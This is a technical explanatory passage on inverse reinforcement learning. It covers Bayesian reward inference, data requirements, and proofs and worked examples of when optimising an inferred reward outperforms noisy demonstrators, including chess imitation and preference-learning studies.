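AVRIL replaces the random walk with variational inference, which adjusts a simple distribution until it resembles the posterior. But AVRIL keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values, which makes it overconfident about the reward. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) introduce QVIRL in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. QVIRL instead trains a neural network to give a mean and a spread for each Q-value, along with the correlations between Q-values. In tests on 100 random grids, its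 90% intervals for the rewards contained the true value 90% of the time, against 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw pixels, which no earlier Bayesian method had done.

Regression-based methods avoid searching over rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* first trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions (behaviour cloning). It then removes the shaping ambiguity by making an assumption about the reward in each state, such as that doing nothing has a known reward. Finally, it evaluates one fixed policy, which is an ordinary regression problem and much easier than finding the best policy.

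The soft-optimal courier shows why this works. Suppose we know that the high street is worth 8 and the detour is worth 6. At the bridge, the log-odds of crossing over taking the detour are 4, so crossing is worth 6 + 4 = 10. The value of the bridge, including the entropy bonus, is then 10.02. At the depot, the log-odds of the canal path over the high street are 1.02, so the canal path is worth 8 + 1.02 = 9.02. Discounting the bridge's value by 0.9 also gives 9.02, so the canal path's immediate reward is 0.

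*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the demonstrator's policy first, but uses a least-squares rule to choose among the rewards that fit it. The rule gives a unique reward, though not necessarily the demonstrator's.

### How much data is needed

With only 20 visits, as in the 15-of-20 example, a rough 95% interval for β(Q(A) − Q(B)) runs from 0.1 to 2.1. With 2,000 visits in the same proportions, the interval would be ten times narrower, from 1.0 to 1.2.

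A very reliable demonstrator makes the size of a gap harder to estimate. If the true gap is 4 and β = 1, there is a 70% chance that 20 visits will contain no mistakes. If there are none, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. A prior keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give general rates for rewards that are weighted sums of d features. With n demonstrations, the min-max method's squared error in the weights and the excess mismatch between the learned and demonstrated runs both shrink in proportion to 1/n. Earlier guarantees for such mismatches shrank only as 1/√n, so halving the bound took four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. They also prove that, for deterministic environments and a demonstrator who fits the model, no method can improve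 on the 1/n rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. The number of demonstrations needed grows roughly in proportion to d.

These guarantees assume a known environment and features rich enough to distinguish different weights. If the demonstrator doesn't fit the model, the estimate still converges to the best-fitting reward, but that reward may be wrong. For random transitions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can both run fast and use as little data as possible.

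Where the demonstrator goes is also evidence about the reward. In one ValueWalk experiment, the demonstrator avoided a square with a reward of −30. ValueWalk had a model of where each move led, so it could treat the avoidance as evidence that the square was bad. AVRIL, which had no model of the environment, rated the square no lower than most others.

The QVIRL experiments show how well a learner can do with few demonstrations. Each of the 100 grids had 64 squares, and the learner saw five demonstrations of five steps from a demonstrator with β = 2. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100, the policy based on ValueWalk's average reward scored 75 and QVIRL's scored 71. In a simulated moon landing, every method tested, including behaviour cloning, matched the expert after 15 demonstrations, and in a highway driving task three were enough.

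## Why can optimising the inferred reward beat the demonstrations?

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator ranks the actions correctly but sometimes takes a worse one, so a learner that recovers the ranking can do better by taking the best action every time.

In the ideal case, the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula with a finite β, and the learner recovers the true reward up to scale and potential shaping and can plan perfectly in the same environment. The greedy policy for the inferred reward is then optimal under the true reward, because neither scale nor shaping changes which action is best in a state. The learner therefore outperforms the demonstrator by however much the demonstrator falls short of optimal.

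### The proof

Write V*(s) for the highest Q-value in state s. Taking action a there gives up V*(s) − Q*(s,a), which we can call the loss of that choice. It is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. With all returns measured under the true reward, the demonstrator's shortfall is the expected discounted sum of the losses along their own runs:

J(π*) − J(π_D) = E[Σ γᵗ (V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ,aₜ))].

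This follows from the definition of Q*(sₜ,aₜ), which is the immediate reward plus γ times the average of V*(sₜ₊₁). After substitution, each term of the sum is, on average, γᵗV*(sₜ) − γᵗ⁺¹V*(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗrₜ. The V* terms cancel in pairs, leaving only V*(s₀), the optimal policy's expected return. The reward terms add up to minus the demonstrator's expected return. This is a version of the performance difference lemma, which *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), a paper on training language models from preferences, credits to Kakade and Langford (2002).

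The real courier loses 1 at the depot on 20% of mornings, an average loss of 0.2. They reach the bridge on 80% of mornings and lose 4 there on 10% of visits, an average loss of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.288 after discounting. Together these losses come to 0.488, the difference between 9 and the courier's average of 8.51.

No loss is negative, so the greedy policy is at least as good as the demonstrator. It is strictly better if the demonstrator ever visits a state where the Q-values are unequal, because a finite β gives the worse actions there some probability.

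Any demonstrator who sometimes takes a worse action has a positive shortfall, even if their most frequent action is the wrong one, so this argument hardly depends on the exponential form of the Boltzmann formula. The formula matters earlier, when the learner infers from the demonstrator's choices which actions are worse.

### How large the gap can be

The formula also limits how much a demonstrator can lose. Taking logarithms gives log π(a|s) = βQ*(s,a) − log Z, where Z is the sum of exp(βQ*(s,a')) over all actions. We can rearrange this to get each Q-value from the action's probability:

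Q*(s,a) = (log π(a|s) + log Z) / β.

For the best action a*, this is V*(s). Averaged over the demonstrator's choices, it is (log Z − H)/β, where H is the entropy of the choice. Subtracting the second from the first gives the average loss in state s:

(H + log π(a*|s)) / β.

At the depot with β = 1, the entropy H is 0.582 and the logarithm of 0.731 is −0.313. Their sum is the loss, 0.269, which matches a 27% chance of losing 1. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019) prove the identity behind this result, that (log Z)/β exceeds the average Q-value by H/β, in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*.

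The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and the entropy of a choice among |A| actions is at most log|A|. The average loss in any state is therefore at most log|A|/β. The discount factors along a run add up to at most 1/(1 − γ), so

J(π*) − J(π_D) ≤ log|A| / (β(1 − γ)).

A lemma about softmax policies in *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (Karbasi, Velegkas and colleagues, 2023) gives the same limit when the Q-values are exact. With two actions, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 6.9.

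No demonstrator can actually lose that much. The entropy reaches log|A| only if all the actions are equally likely, in which case they have equal Q-values and there is nothing to lose. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) has a tighter limit for a single choice, W((|A| − 1)/e)/β, where W(x) is the number w for which weʷ = x. With β = 1, the two limits on the average loss per choice compare as follows:

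| Actions | log\|A\| | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.63 |

For two actions, the expected loss is largest when their Q-values differ by 1.28/β, where the demonstrator takes the better action 78% of the time. As the difference grows, each mistake loses more reward but mistakes become rarer, and beyond 1.28/β the drop in frequency outweighs the larger loss per mistake. A demonstrator who faces this worst-case choice at every step forever, whatever it does, loses the full 0.278/(β(1 − γ)).

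The room for improvement therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/β. It grows with the number of decisions and, slowly, with the number of options.

### A ten-step task

A small loss per choice can still ruin most runs. Suppose an undiscounted task has ten steps with two actions each, and it pays 1 point at the end only if every step was right. Until the demonstrator makes a mistake, the right action has a Q-value of 1 and the wrong one 0. With β = 1, the demonstrator takes the right action with probability 0.731. After the first mistake, both actions are worth 0 and the demonstrator chooses at random.

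The chance of ten right steps in a row is 0.731¹⁰, or 4.4%. The greedy policy succeeds every time, so its expected return is 1, compared with 0.044 for the demonstrator. The demonstrator never prefers a wrong action and has only about a one in four chance of slipping at each step, but a single slip makes the return 0.

Fifty demonstrations would contain about two perfect runs on average, with an 89% chance of at least one. So the learner easily beats the average demonstration but usually only ties the best one. In a twenty-step version, the demonstrator would succeed only about once in 500 attempts, so the learner would probably beat all fifty.

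This assumes the learner has recovered the reward, which is harder than it looks. In the ten-step task, only about three of the fifty runs reach the last step without a mistake. Without other information about which final action is rewarded, the learner has to follow the majority of those three choices, which is wrong 18% of the time. A learner that picks the wrong final action fails on every run and does worse than the demonstrator. With 500 demonstrations, it would have about thirty choices to go by, and the risk of error would fall below 1%.

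This problem is much worse in the twenty-step version, because only about one run in 400 reaches the final step without a mistake. Long tasks leave the learner the most room to improve on the best demonstration, but they also provide the least evidence about what to do at the end of a good run. The learner can overcome this if the same features matter throughout the task, because what it infers from the early steps then also applies to the late ones.

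### Why the fitted policy only ties

An IRL method that fits a noisy model of the demonstrator produces two policies. One is the fitted model, which reproduces the demonstrator's apparent randomness, and the other is the greedy policy for the inferred reward. We have reason to expect only the greedy policy to outperform the demonstrator.

The best-fitting maximum causal entropy model, for example, matches the demonstrator's expected feature totals. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the fitted policy earns exactly the demonstrator's expected return under that reward, even if the inferred weights are badly wrong.

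We can check this on the ten-step task, with success as the only feature. Only one of the 1,024 possible runs earns the point. The maximum entropy model gives that run a weight of e^β and each of the others a weight of 1, so it predicts success with probability e^β/(e^β + 1,023). This equals the demonstrator's 4.4% when β = 3.84. Runs sampled from the fitted model succeed 4.4% of the time, but a policy that optimises the model's reward always succeeds.

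The fitted β differs from the demonstrator's β of 1 because the demonstrator follows the softmax over Q* and the fitted model doesn't. A soft-optimal demonstrator with β = 1 would succeed only 0.27% of the time, because the entropy bonus for spreading its choices over a thousand failing runs outweighs a reward of 1. The mismatch distorts the scale of the inferred reward but doesn't affect which run is best in this task.

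A learner that correctly fits the softmax over Q* also reproduces the demonstrator's probabilities, and so their success rate. It can improve by keeping the inferred Q-values and acting with a larger β than the one it fitted:

| β used when acting | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 (as fitted) | 4.4% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 94% |
| Infinite (greedy) | 100% |

Every row uses the same demonstrations and the same inferred reward. The whole gain comes from removing the randomness.

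### When the inferred reward is slightly wrong

No learner recovers the reward exactly from a finite number of demonstrations. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a sufficient condition for outperforming the demonstrator anyway. They write the inferred reward as R̂(s) = w·φ(s), with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1, and the true reward as R*(s) = R̂(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the error in state s. The learned policy π̂ has a higher expected return than the average demonstration if

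J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ).

J(D) is the average return of the demonstrations under the true reward, and ‖ε‖ is the largest absolute error in any state. ε_Φ is the largest difference in any one feature total between the learned policy and the truly optimal one.

The left side is how far the demonstrations' return falls short of the optimal policy's, and the right side bounds how far the learned policy's return can fall short. If the learned policy's shortfall is smaller, its return is higher than the demonstrations'. The proof splits the gap between the optimal and learned policies' returns into two parts. The first is the gap under the inferred reward, w·(μ(π*) − μ(π̂)), which is at most ε_Φ. The second comes from errors in the inferred reward. In the worst case, the inferred reward is too low by ‖ε‖ in every state the optimal policy visits and too high by ‖ε‖ in every state the learned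 policy visits. Over an infinite horizon, these discounted errors add up to 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.02 per state makes the error term 2 × 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.4. If the demonstrator's return is 0.5 below the optimum, the condition holds only when ε_Φ is below 0.1. If it is 0.3 below the optimum, the condition fails. At γ = 0.99, the same error per state would make the error term 4.

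If the learned policy is exactly optimal under the inferred reward, we can drop ε_Φ. No policy, including π*, then scores higher than π̂ under R̂, so the first part of the difference is zero or negative. The condition becomes

J(π*) − J(D) > 2‖ε‖/(1 − γ).

Combining this with the limit on a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's losses shows how accurate the inferred reward has to be. With two actions per state, the demonstrator's expected shortfall is at most 0.278/(β(1 − γ)). Both sides of the condition contain 1/(1 − γ), which cancels, so for a typical set of demonstrations the condition can hold only if the error per state is below 0.139/β. This limit falls as β rises, so the learner has to know the reward more accurately when the demonstrator is more reliable. An error of 0.02 is well below the limit of 0.139 at β = 1, but it exceeds the limit of 0.0139 at β = 10, which removes the guarantee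 however long the task lasts.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. It counts every difference between the two rewards as an error, even harmless ones such as potential shaping, so we should compare the true reward with the closest equivalent version of the inferred reward. Even then, the condition is based on the worst case, where all the errors favour the wrong policy, whereas real errors may partly cancel.

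A learner also can't use this condition to predict whether it will succeed, because checking the condition requires the true reward. Brown and colleagues use it mainly as a guide to what a method should improve. They think a reinforcement learning algorithm can keep ε_Φ small once the reward is right, so they focus on reducing the error in the reward by ranking runs of different quality.

### Using only the signs of the rewards

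A learner can also beat a demonstrator without a model of their mistakes, if it has some other information about the reward. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007), this information is the sign of each feature's weight in the reward. The designer defines every feature so that more of it never lowers the reward. The weights are then zero or positive, and we can scale them to add up to 1, but the learner doesn't know their sizes.

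Instead of matching the demonstrator's features, Syed and Schapire look for the policy with the largest advantage over the demonstrator under the least favourable weights:

v* = max over policies π of [min over weights w of w·(μ(π) − μ(π_D))].

Choosing a policy without knowing the true reward weights can be treated as a game between a learner, who picks the policy, and an opponent, who then picks the weights. The policy can be a random mixture of the kind Abbeel and Ng used. Suppose the demonstrator's feature totals are 4 for speed and 5 for safety, and some available policy has totals of 6 and 6. That policy is ahead by 2 on speed and 1 on safety. Any weighted average of these leads is at least 1, so the policy beats the demonstrator by at least 1 point whatever the true weights are.

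The value v* is never negative because, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent has to pick the weights first. The learner can then choose an optimal policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator. The value is positive exactly when some policy or mixture of policies has a higher total than the demonstrator on every feature. With high probability, the learned policy's return is at least J(π_D) + v* − ε, where ε covers errors from limited data and approximate planning. Unlike the guarantee for feature matching, this one doesn't limit how far the return can exceed the demonstrator's.

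The algorithm starts with equal weights on all the features. In each round it finds an optimal policy for the current weights and compares the policy's feature totals with the demonstrator's. It then shifts weight towards the features on which the policy does worst relative to the demonstrator, so that the next policy has to do better on them. The algorithm returns an equal mixture of the policies from all the rounds. The number of rounds grows as log k, where k is the number of features, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

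Syed and Schapire tested both algorithms on a simulated three-lane highway, with features that reward speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Demonstrator | Measure | Demonstrator's result | Feature matching | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Speed | Fast | Fast | Fast |
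| Fast | Collisions per second | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Speed | Slow | Slow | Medium |
| Bad | Collisions per second | 2.23 | 2.23 | 0 |
| Bad | Off-road events per second | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |

The results for the fast driver show how cautious the method is. The learner could have avoided all collisions by slowing down, but it would then have done worse than the driver if the driver cared only about speed. So it kept the same speed and collided about half as often.

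With the bad driver, the demonstrations contributed little to the improvement. When Syed and Schapire ran the algorithm with no demonstrator, the learned policy also drove at medium speed with no collisions or off-road events, so the signs of the features were enough to produce that policy. Those signs also determine what counts as an improvement here, since a driver who wanted to hit other cars would have given the learned policy a very low score.

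If the designer isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. But any policy that gains on one loses on the other, and the opponent can put all the weight on the loss. If the designer does this for every feature, v* falls to zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the demonstrator, so any improvement depends entirely on what the designer already knows about which features are good or bad.

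Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, apply a similar approach to questions that have many acceptable answers, as when a language model is trained on worked solutions. They assume that the true reward belongs to a known set of candidates, but assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among answers. Under that assumption, they prove that maximum likelihood can fail, because it fits the demonstrator's whole distribution over answers, which may be far more complicated than the rule for which answers are correct.

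Their own method guarantees that the learner's expected reward is at most ε below the demonstrator's, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. This bound allows the learner to outperform the demonstrator but doesn't guarantee that it will. Without known signs or a model of the demonstrator's mistakes, the learner has no general way to tell which demonstrated answers to avoid.

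## What does an inferred reward add to copying the demonstrator's most frequent action?

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes the best action in each state more often than any other. A learner could therefore count the demonstrator's choices in each state and always take the most common one, without inferring a reward. In the environment where it watched the demonstrator, this learner would reach the same policy as one that infers a reward of unrestricted form and optimises it.

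### Turning any policy into a reward

Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and define

Q(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s).

With these Q-values, exp(βQ(s,a)) is just π(a|s), and the probabilities already add up to 1, so the Boltzmann formula gives back π. Next, work out the reward from these Q-values, as in ValueWalk:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × (the average, over the possible next states s', of the highest Q(s',a')).

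Q is then Q* for this reward, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with reward R would behave exactly like π, however foolish π is. For the real courier, with β = 1, the construction gives:

| State | Action | Frequency | Q-value | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Canal path | 80% | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Depot | High street | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Bridge | Cross | 90% | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Bridge | Go round | 10% | −2.30 | −2.30 |

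The optimal policy for this reward is to take the canal path and cross. We could have found the same policy by picking the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state.

Other rewards fit the courier's behavior equally well, but they differ from this one only by scale and potential shaping, so they all lead to the same policy. Even with limited data, if the reward is unrestricted, the maximum-likelihood fit reproduces the observed action proportions in every state the demonstrator visited, so the learner still takes the action it saw most often in each one.

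Skalse and Abate mention the equivalence in a footnote. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) uses it in an algorithm that works backwards through the environment, computing each reward directly from the log-probabilities without a search. *NeuRL* (2022) applies the same formula to animal behavior. Because its learned reward can reproduce an "arbitrary demonstrated behavior distribution", a perfect fit doesn't confirm the model, as in the courier example.

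The equivalence also holds for learners that remove only some of the randomness. Lowering a cloned policy's sampling temperature τ usually means raising each action's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. For a Boltzmann policy, this turns exp(βQ*) into exp((β/τ)Q*), so a temperature of 0.5 doubles β. In the ten-step task, sampling at this temperature could raise a perfect clone's success rate from 4.4% to 28%, the same improvement as inferring Q-values and doubling β.

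### Outplaying chess players without a reward

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a learner can perform by imitation alone. Its data came from about a billion games that people played on the chess site Lichess in 2023. The researchers trained separate transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model learned to predict the next character in a game's written record, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

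Zhang and colleagues first prove that plain imitation can't beat the best player. Suppose that k players are equally likely to supply the move in any position, and that player i chooses move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A model that fits the data perfectly will play y with the average probability,

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x).

Expected reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities, so the model's expected reward is the average of the players' expected rewards and can't exceed the best player's.

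Sampling at a low temperature avoids this by favouring the move that the players choose most often, which amounts to a majority vote. It outperforms every player if the majority's choice does. Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens with a single expert who is perfect except for occasional random actions. They also prove it for a group of experts who are each perfect in their own area and choose at random elsewhere, because the random choices are spread over all the options while the correct ones all fall on the best.

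Each chess model's rating comes from 300 games against the Stockfish chess engine. At a temperature of 0.001, where the model almost always picks its most likely output, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed 1500.

The gains came mostly from a small number of positions. Over 100 games played by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some. Its moves still matched Stockfish's first choice only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%, but it made fewer of the blunders that decide games between weak players.

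Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed because its training games were less diverse. They think a 1000-rated player is roughly a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player is not a noisy 2000-rated one. In positions that came up often enough to measure, the players' moves became less varied as the rating cap rose. This only weakly supports their explanation, because variety also falls when players agree on bad moves. If the stronger players share their remaining mistakes, inferring an unrestricted Boltzmann reward wouldn't have helped, because it would have favoured the same moves.

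### When a crowd knows more than its members

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separate three ways in which an imitator can outperform everyone it imitates. They built a large set of facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each believed some of these facts and some falsehoods. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the experts' writings.

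In the simplest case, the experts' errors are independent. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% of them right when it always gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's. A correct answer that only 20% of experts give can still be the most common one, because the other 80% disagree with each other. If half of the experts shared one misconception, the model would repeat it.

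Abreu and colleagues accept that non-experts often share misconceptions, so they also study experts who write mainly about what they know. This drops the assumption in the proof above that every expert is equally likely to comment on everything. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each answer only questions in their own field, always correctly, and would get any others wrong. On a test split equally between the two fields, each would score 50%, while a perfect imitator of their combined answers would score 100% even at temperature 1. In the experiments, the model could be highly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept to their subjects.

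In the last case, no expert could answer the question. For example, it might combine a fact known only to one expert with a fact known only to another. The model has no majority answer to follow, so it has to find a structure that the experts' separate facts share. An inferred reward can supply such a structure for actions.

### States the demonstrator never visited

Suppose the courier company opens a second depot, from which the bridge is three steps away and the high street still leads straight to the customer. The courier has never worked there, so a learner has none of the courier's choices from that depot to count. If it copies the courier's habit of heading for the bridge, its return will be 0.9³ × 10 ≈ 7.3. A learner that has recovered the original rewards and knows the new map can work out that the high street is now better, with a return of 8.

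An unrestricted reward wouldn't help, because the construction above needs action probabilities for every state. The learner has to assume something linking the new state to the old ones, such as that the courier cares only about how they arrive. Starting in a different place doesn't give the reward an advantage if the demonstrator's habits already cover that place, because copying the most frequent actions there works as well as using the reward.

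A clone can also generalise. After about 15 moves, almost every chess position is new, so Zhang and colleagues' models can't have relied on counting alone and must have treated new positions like similar old ones. The case for inferring a reward is therefore that rewards may generalise better than policies or need fewer examples. Whether they do depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler.

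### Is a reward simpler than a policy?

On a 10-by-10 grid with four possible moves in each square, there are 4¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) policies that assign one fixed move to each square. If we know the demonstrator is heading for a single goal square, there are only 100 possible rewards, one for each square. The number of examples needed to choose among candidates typically grows with the natural logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 139 for the policies and 4.6 for the rewards. Once the learner knows the goal, it can plan a route from any square, including those the demonstrator never visited.

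The advantage comes from ruling out policies. A cloner restricted to the 100 policies that head for some goal square would have just as few candidates. Listing such policies is hard for a realistic task, but inferring a simple reward and then planning is a practical way to search them.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine this argument for language models trained on human preferences, where the data are pairs of answers labelled with the one a person preferred. Developers can fit the language model to these preferences directly, or first train a reward model to predict them and then optimise the language model against it. Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same policy if the possible rewards correspond one-to-one with the possible policies and the optimisation is perfect. In this correspondence, which is close to the construction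 above, each answer's reward is the sum of a policy's log-probabilities. They also point out that the traditional argument for inferring rewards, which they trace to Ng and Russell, relies on an unstated assumption that there are far fewer rewards than policies.

In practice, the two-stage route works better. On a task of summarising text, Swamy and colleagues gave both methods the same preferences, starting model and optimisation algorithm, and another language model, GPT-4o, preferred the summaries from the two-stage route. They then tested several possible reasons:

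- **More samples to learn from.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely improved the results.
- **More varied data for the reward model.** The second stage still helped when all the training summaries came from one model.
- **Rewards that are easier to learn.** Reward models that scored a whole summary at once predicted unseen preferences better than those that had to add up a score for each word or word fragment, as a policy does.

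Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, training finds a simple reward, and the second stage only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In support, they found that reward models much smaller than the language model were almost as good at picking the best of several summaries, and that much larger ones were no better.

Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. Their evidence also comes from comparisons, which directly identify the worse answer, while demonstrations don't. So the experiment makes it plausible that rewards can be easier to learn than policies, but it doesn't measure how many demonstrations an IRL method would save. A policy can also be easier to learn than the reward behind it. For example, "always keep right" is a simple policy for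 a driver, but the reasons for it include the law, the risk of a collision and what other drivers expect.

Joshi and colleagues have a stronger theoretical argument for demonstrations, at least when the demonstrator always answers correctly. Any small set of candidate policies can be converted into an equally small set of candidate rewards by giving a reward of 1 to every answer that the policy might produce. The reverse conversion fails because if a question has two correct answers, a single reward allows infinitely many correct policies, one for each way of mixing the two. Assuming that the reward comes from a small set is therefore weaker than assuming that the policy does.

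A learner needs the right method to benefit from an inferred reward. Suppose there are two candidate rules for marking one question. The true rule accepts answer X and 100 others, while the false rule accepts X and 99 others that the true rule rejects. The demonstrator always answers X. If the learner assumes that the demonstrator picks evenly among the correct answers, each demonstration has a probability of 1/101 under the true rule and 1/100 under the false one. Maximum likelihood then favours the false rule however many demonstrations there are. A learner that picks evenly among the answers this rule accepts will be right only 1% of the time, whereas copying the demonstrator's most frequent answer would be right every time.

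The method that Joshi and colleagues propose gives every candidate reward a weight, starting at 1, and chooses the answer with the largest weighted vote. It then looks at the demonstrator's answer and updates the weights:

1. It drops every reward that marks the demonstrator's answer wrong.
2. It doubles the weight of every remaining reward that marks the learner's own answer wrong.

The learner's answer had the largest vote, so the second step adds no more weight than the first removes. The total weight therefore never exceeds the number of candidates, N. But the true reward's weight doubles with each mistake, so after M mistakes 2ᴹ ≤ N. With 1,000 candidates, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, even though nobody tells it which answers were wrong. A simple majority vote among the surviving candidates can make hundreds of mistakes.

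### Moving to an environment with different dynamics

A reward can also help when the consequences of actions change. Suppose the city closes the bridge to cyclists, so the courier has to take a detour. The canal path is then worth 5.4 and the high street 8. A cloner that sticks to the most frequent action at the depot still takes the canal path. Even the reward we built from the courier's log-probabilities favours the high street, giving it −1.61 and the canal path with the detour −2.20.

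Suppose instead that a flood cuts off the canal path before the bridge, and anyone who takes it delivers nothing and earns 0. The constructed reward still gives the canal path −0.13, which is above the high street's −1.61, so the learner takes the canal path. Because of the shaping ambiguity, the path's reward included part of the value of reaching the bridge. For the same reason, Skalse and Abate conclude that none of the standard models can guarantee correct optimal policies once the dynamics change.

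Cao and colleagues showed that watching the demonstrator in a second, sufficiently different environment can remove this ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose a new environment after each demonstration. It picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The demonstrators are soft-optimal, with a known β.

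The experiments tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. In one set of ten training environments, the differences between environments were about equal; in another, they were uneven. The score is the largest shortfall across 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations (multiplied by 100 here; lower is better).

| Method | Environments watched | Even set | Uneven set |
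|---|---|---|---|
| Infer reward, learner chooses | Several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Infer reward, each in turn | Several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer reward | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, cloning transferred better than inferring a reward. On the even set, robust imitation, which learns one policy from varied environments without inferring a reward, also did well, so most of the improvement came from seeing demonstrations in several environments. On the uneven set, inferring a reward from each environment in turn was barely better than cloning from one, and it had a clear advantage only when the learner chose its environments well.

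The best environments to watch were sometimes ones where the demonstrator couldn't succeed. In a test with random mazes, the learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. A soft-optimal demonstrator wanders evenly around such a maze, which shows that all the squares it can reach are equally rewarding. When the learner chose its mazes, it did as well after 20 demonstrations as it did after 100 when it took them in turn.

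Villin and colleagues also prove that the shortfall across the training environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In a new environment, an extra error can remain if the best policy there depends on something no training environment revealed. They cite another 2026 result, by Hao and colleagues, which gives guarantees for transfer from one environment to a particular target if the demonstrations cover the states that matter in the target.

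These experiments don't test whether the learner can outperform the demonstrator. Villin and colleagues include the entropy bonus in the score, so the soft-optimal demonstrator already has the highest possible score.

### When the most frequent action is not the best

An inferred reward can improve on copying a soft-optimal demonstrator's most frequent action, even in the original environment with unlimited data, because the entropy bonus can make a worse action the most frequent one. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, while action B gives no reward itself but leads to a choice of ten options that each give 0.5. There is no discounting, and β = 1.

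The soft value of A is 1, and the soft value of B is 0.5 + log 10 ≈ 2.80. The log 10 term, about 2.30, is a bonus for choosing evenly among ten options. The demonstrator therefore takes B with probability e^2.80/(e^2.80 + e¹), or 86%, and earns 0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × 0.5 = 0.57 on average. A learner that copies the most frequent action always takes B and earns 0.5, less than the demonstrator.

Inferring a reward helps only if the learner uses the right model of the demonstrator. For the softmax over Q*, we can use the construction from the start of this section. For the soft-optimal model, the log-probabilities themselves can again serve as the reward. The formula in *IQ-Learn* (2021) gives the same result, because it replaces the highest Q-value in the next state with log Σ exp Q(s',a'), which is zero when Q is log π. The two models turn the same behaviour into different rewards:

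| | Softmax over Q* | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for A | −1.96 | −1.96 |
| Reward for B | 2.15 | −0.15 |
| Reward for each option after B | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| Total for B and one option | −0.15 | −2.46 |
| Best choice under this reward | B | A |
| True return | 0.5 | 1 |

Both rewards reproduce the demonstrator's choices exactly. Under the soft-optimal model, A's total is 0.5 higher than B's, which is the true difference. A learner that optimises this reward earns 1.

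Even here, the learner could succeed without a reward by copying the most frequent complete run. The demonstrator takes A on 14% of runs, but each option after B on only 8.6%. Copying works because the environment is deterministic, so the probability of a run increases with its return. It would fail if chance affected the outcome, since a run might then be common only because the environment often produced it.

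A similar problem can arise when a learner splits one decision into several. Zhang and colleagues' chess models output their moves one character at a time. Suppose 40% of players would make the same pawn move and the other 60% would split evenly among six knight moves. A model that always picks the most likely next character will start with N, for knight, and output a move that only 10% of players would make.

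If the demonstrator is reliable enough, its most frequent action is also the best one. In the A/B example, the bonus for B is (log 10)/β, which exceeds the 0.5 difference in reward only if β is below 4.6. At β = 10, the demonstrator takes A 94% of the time.

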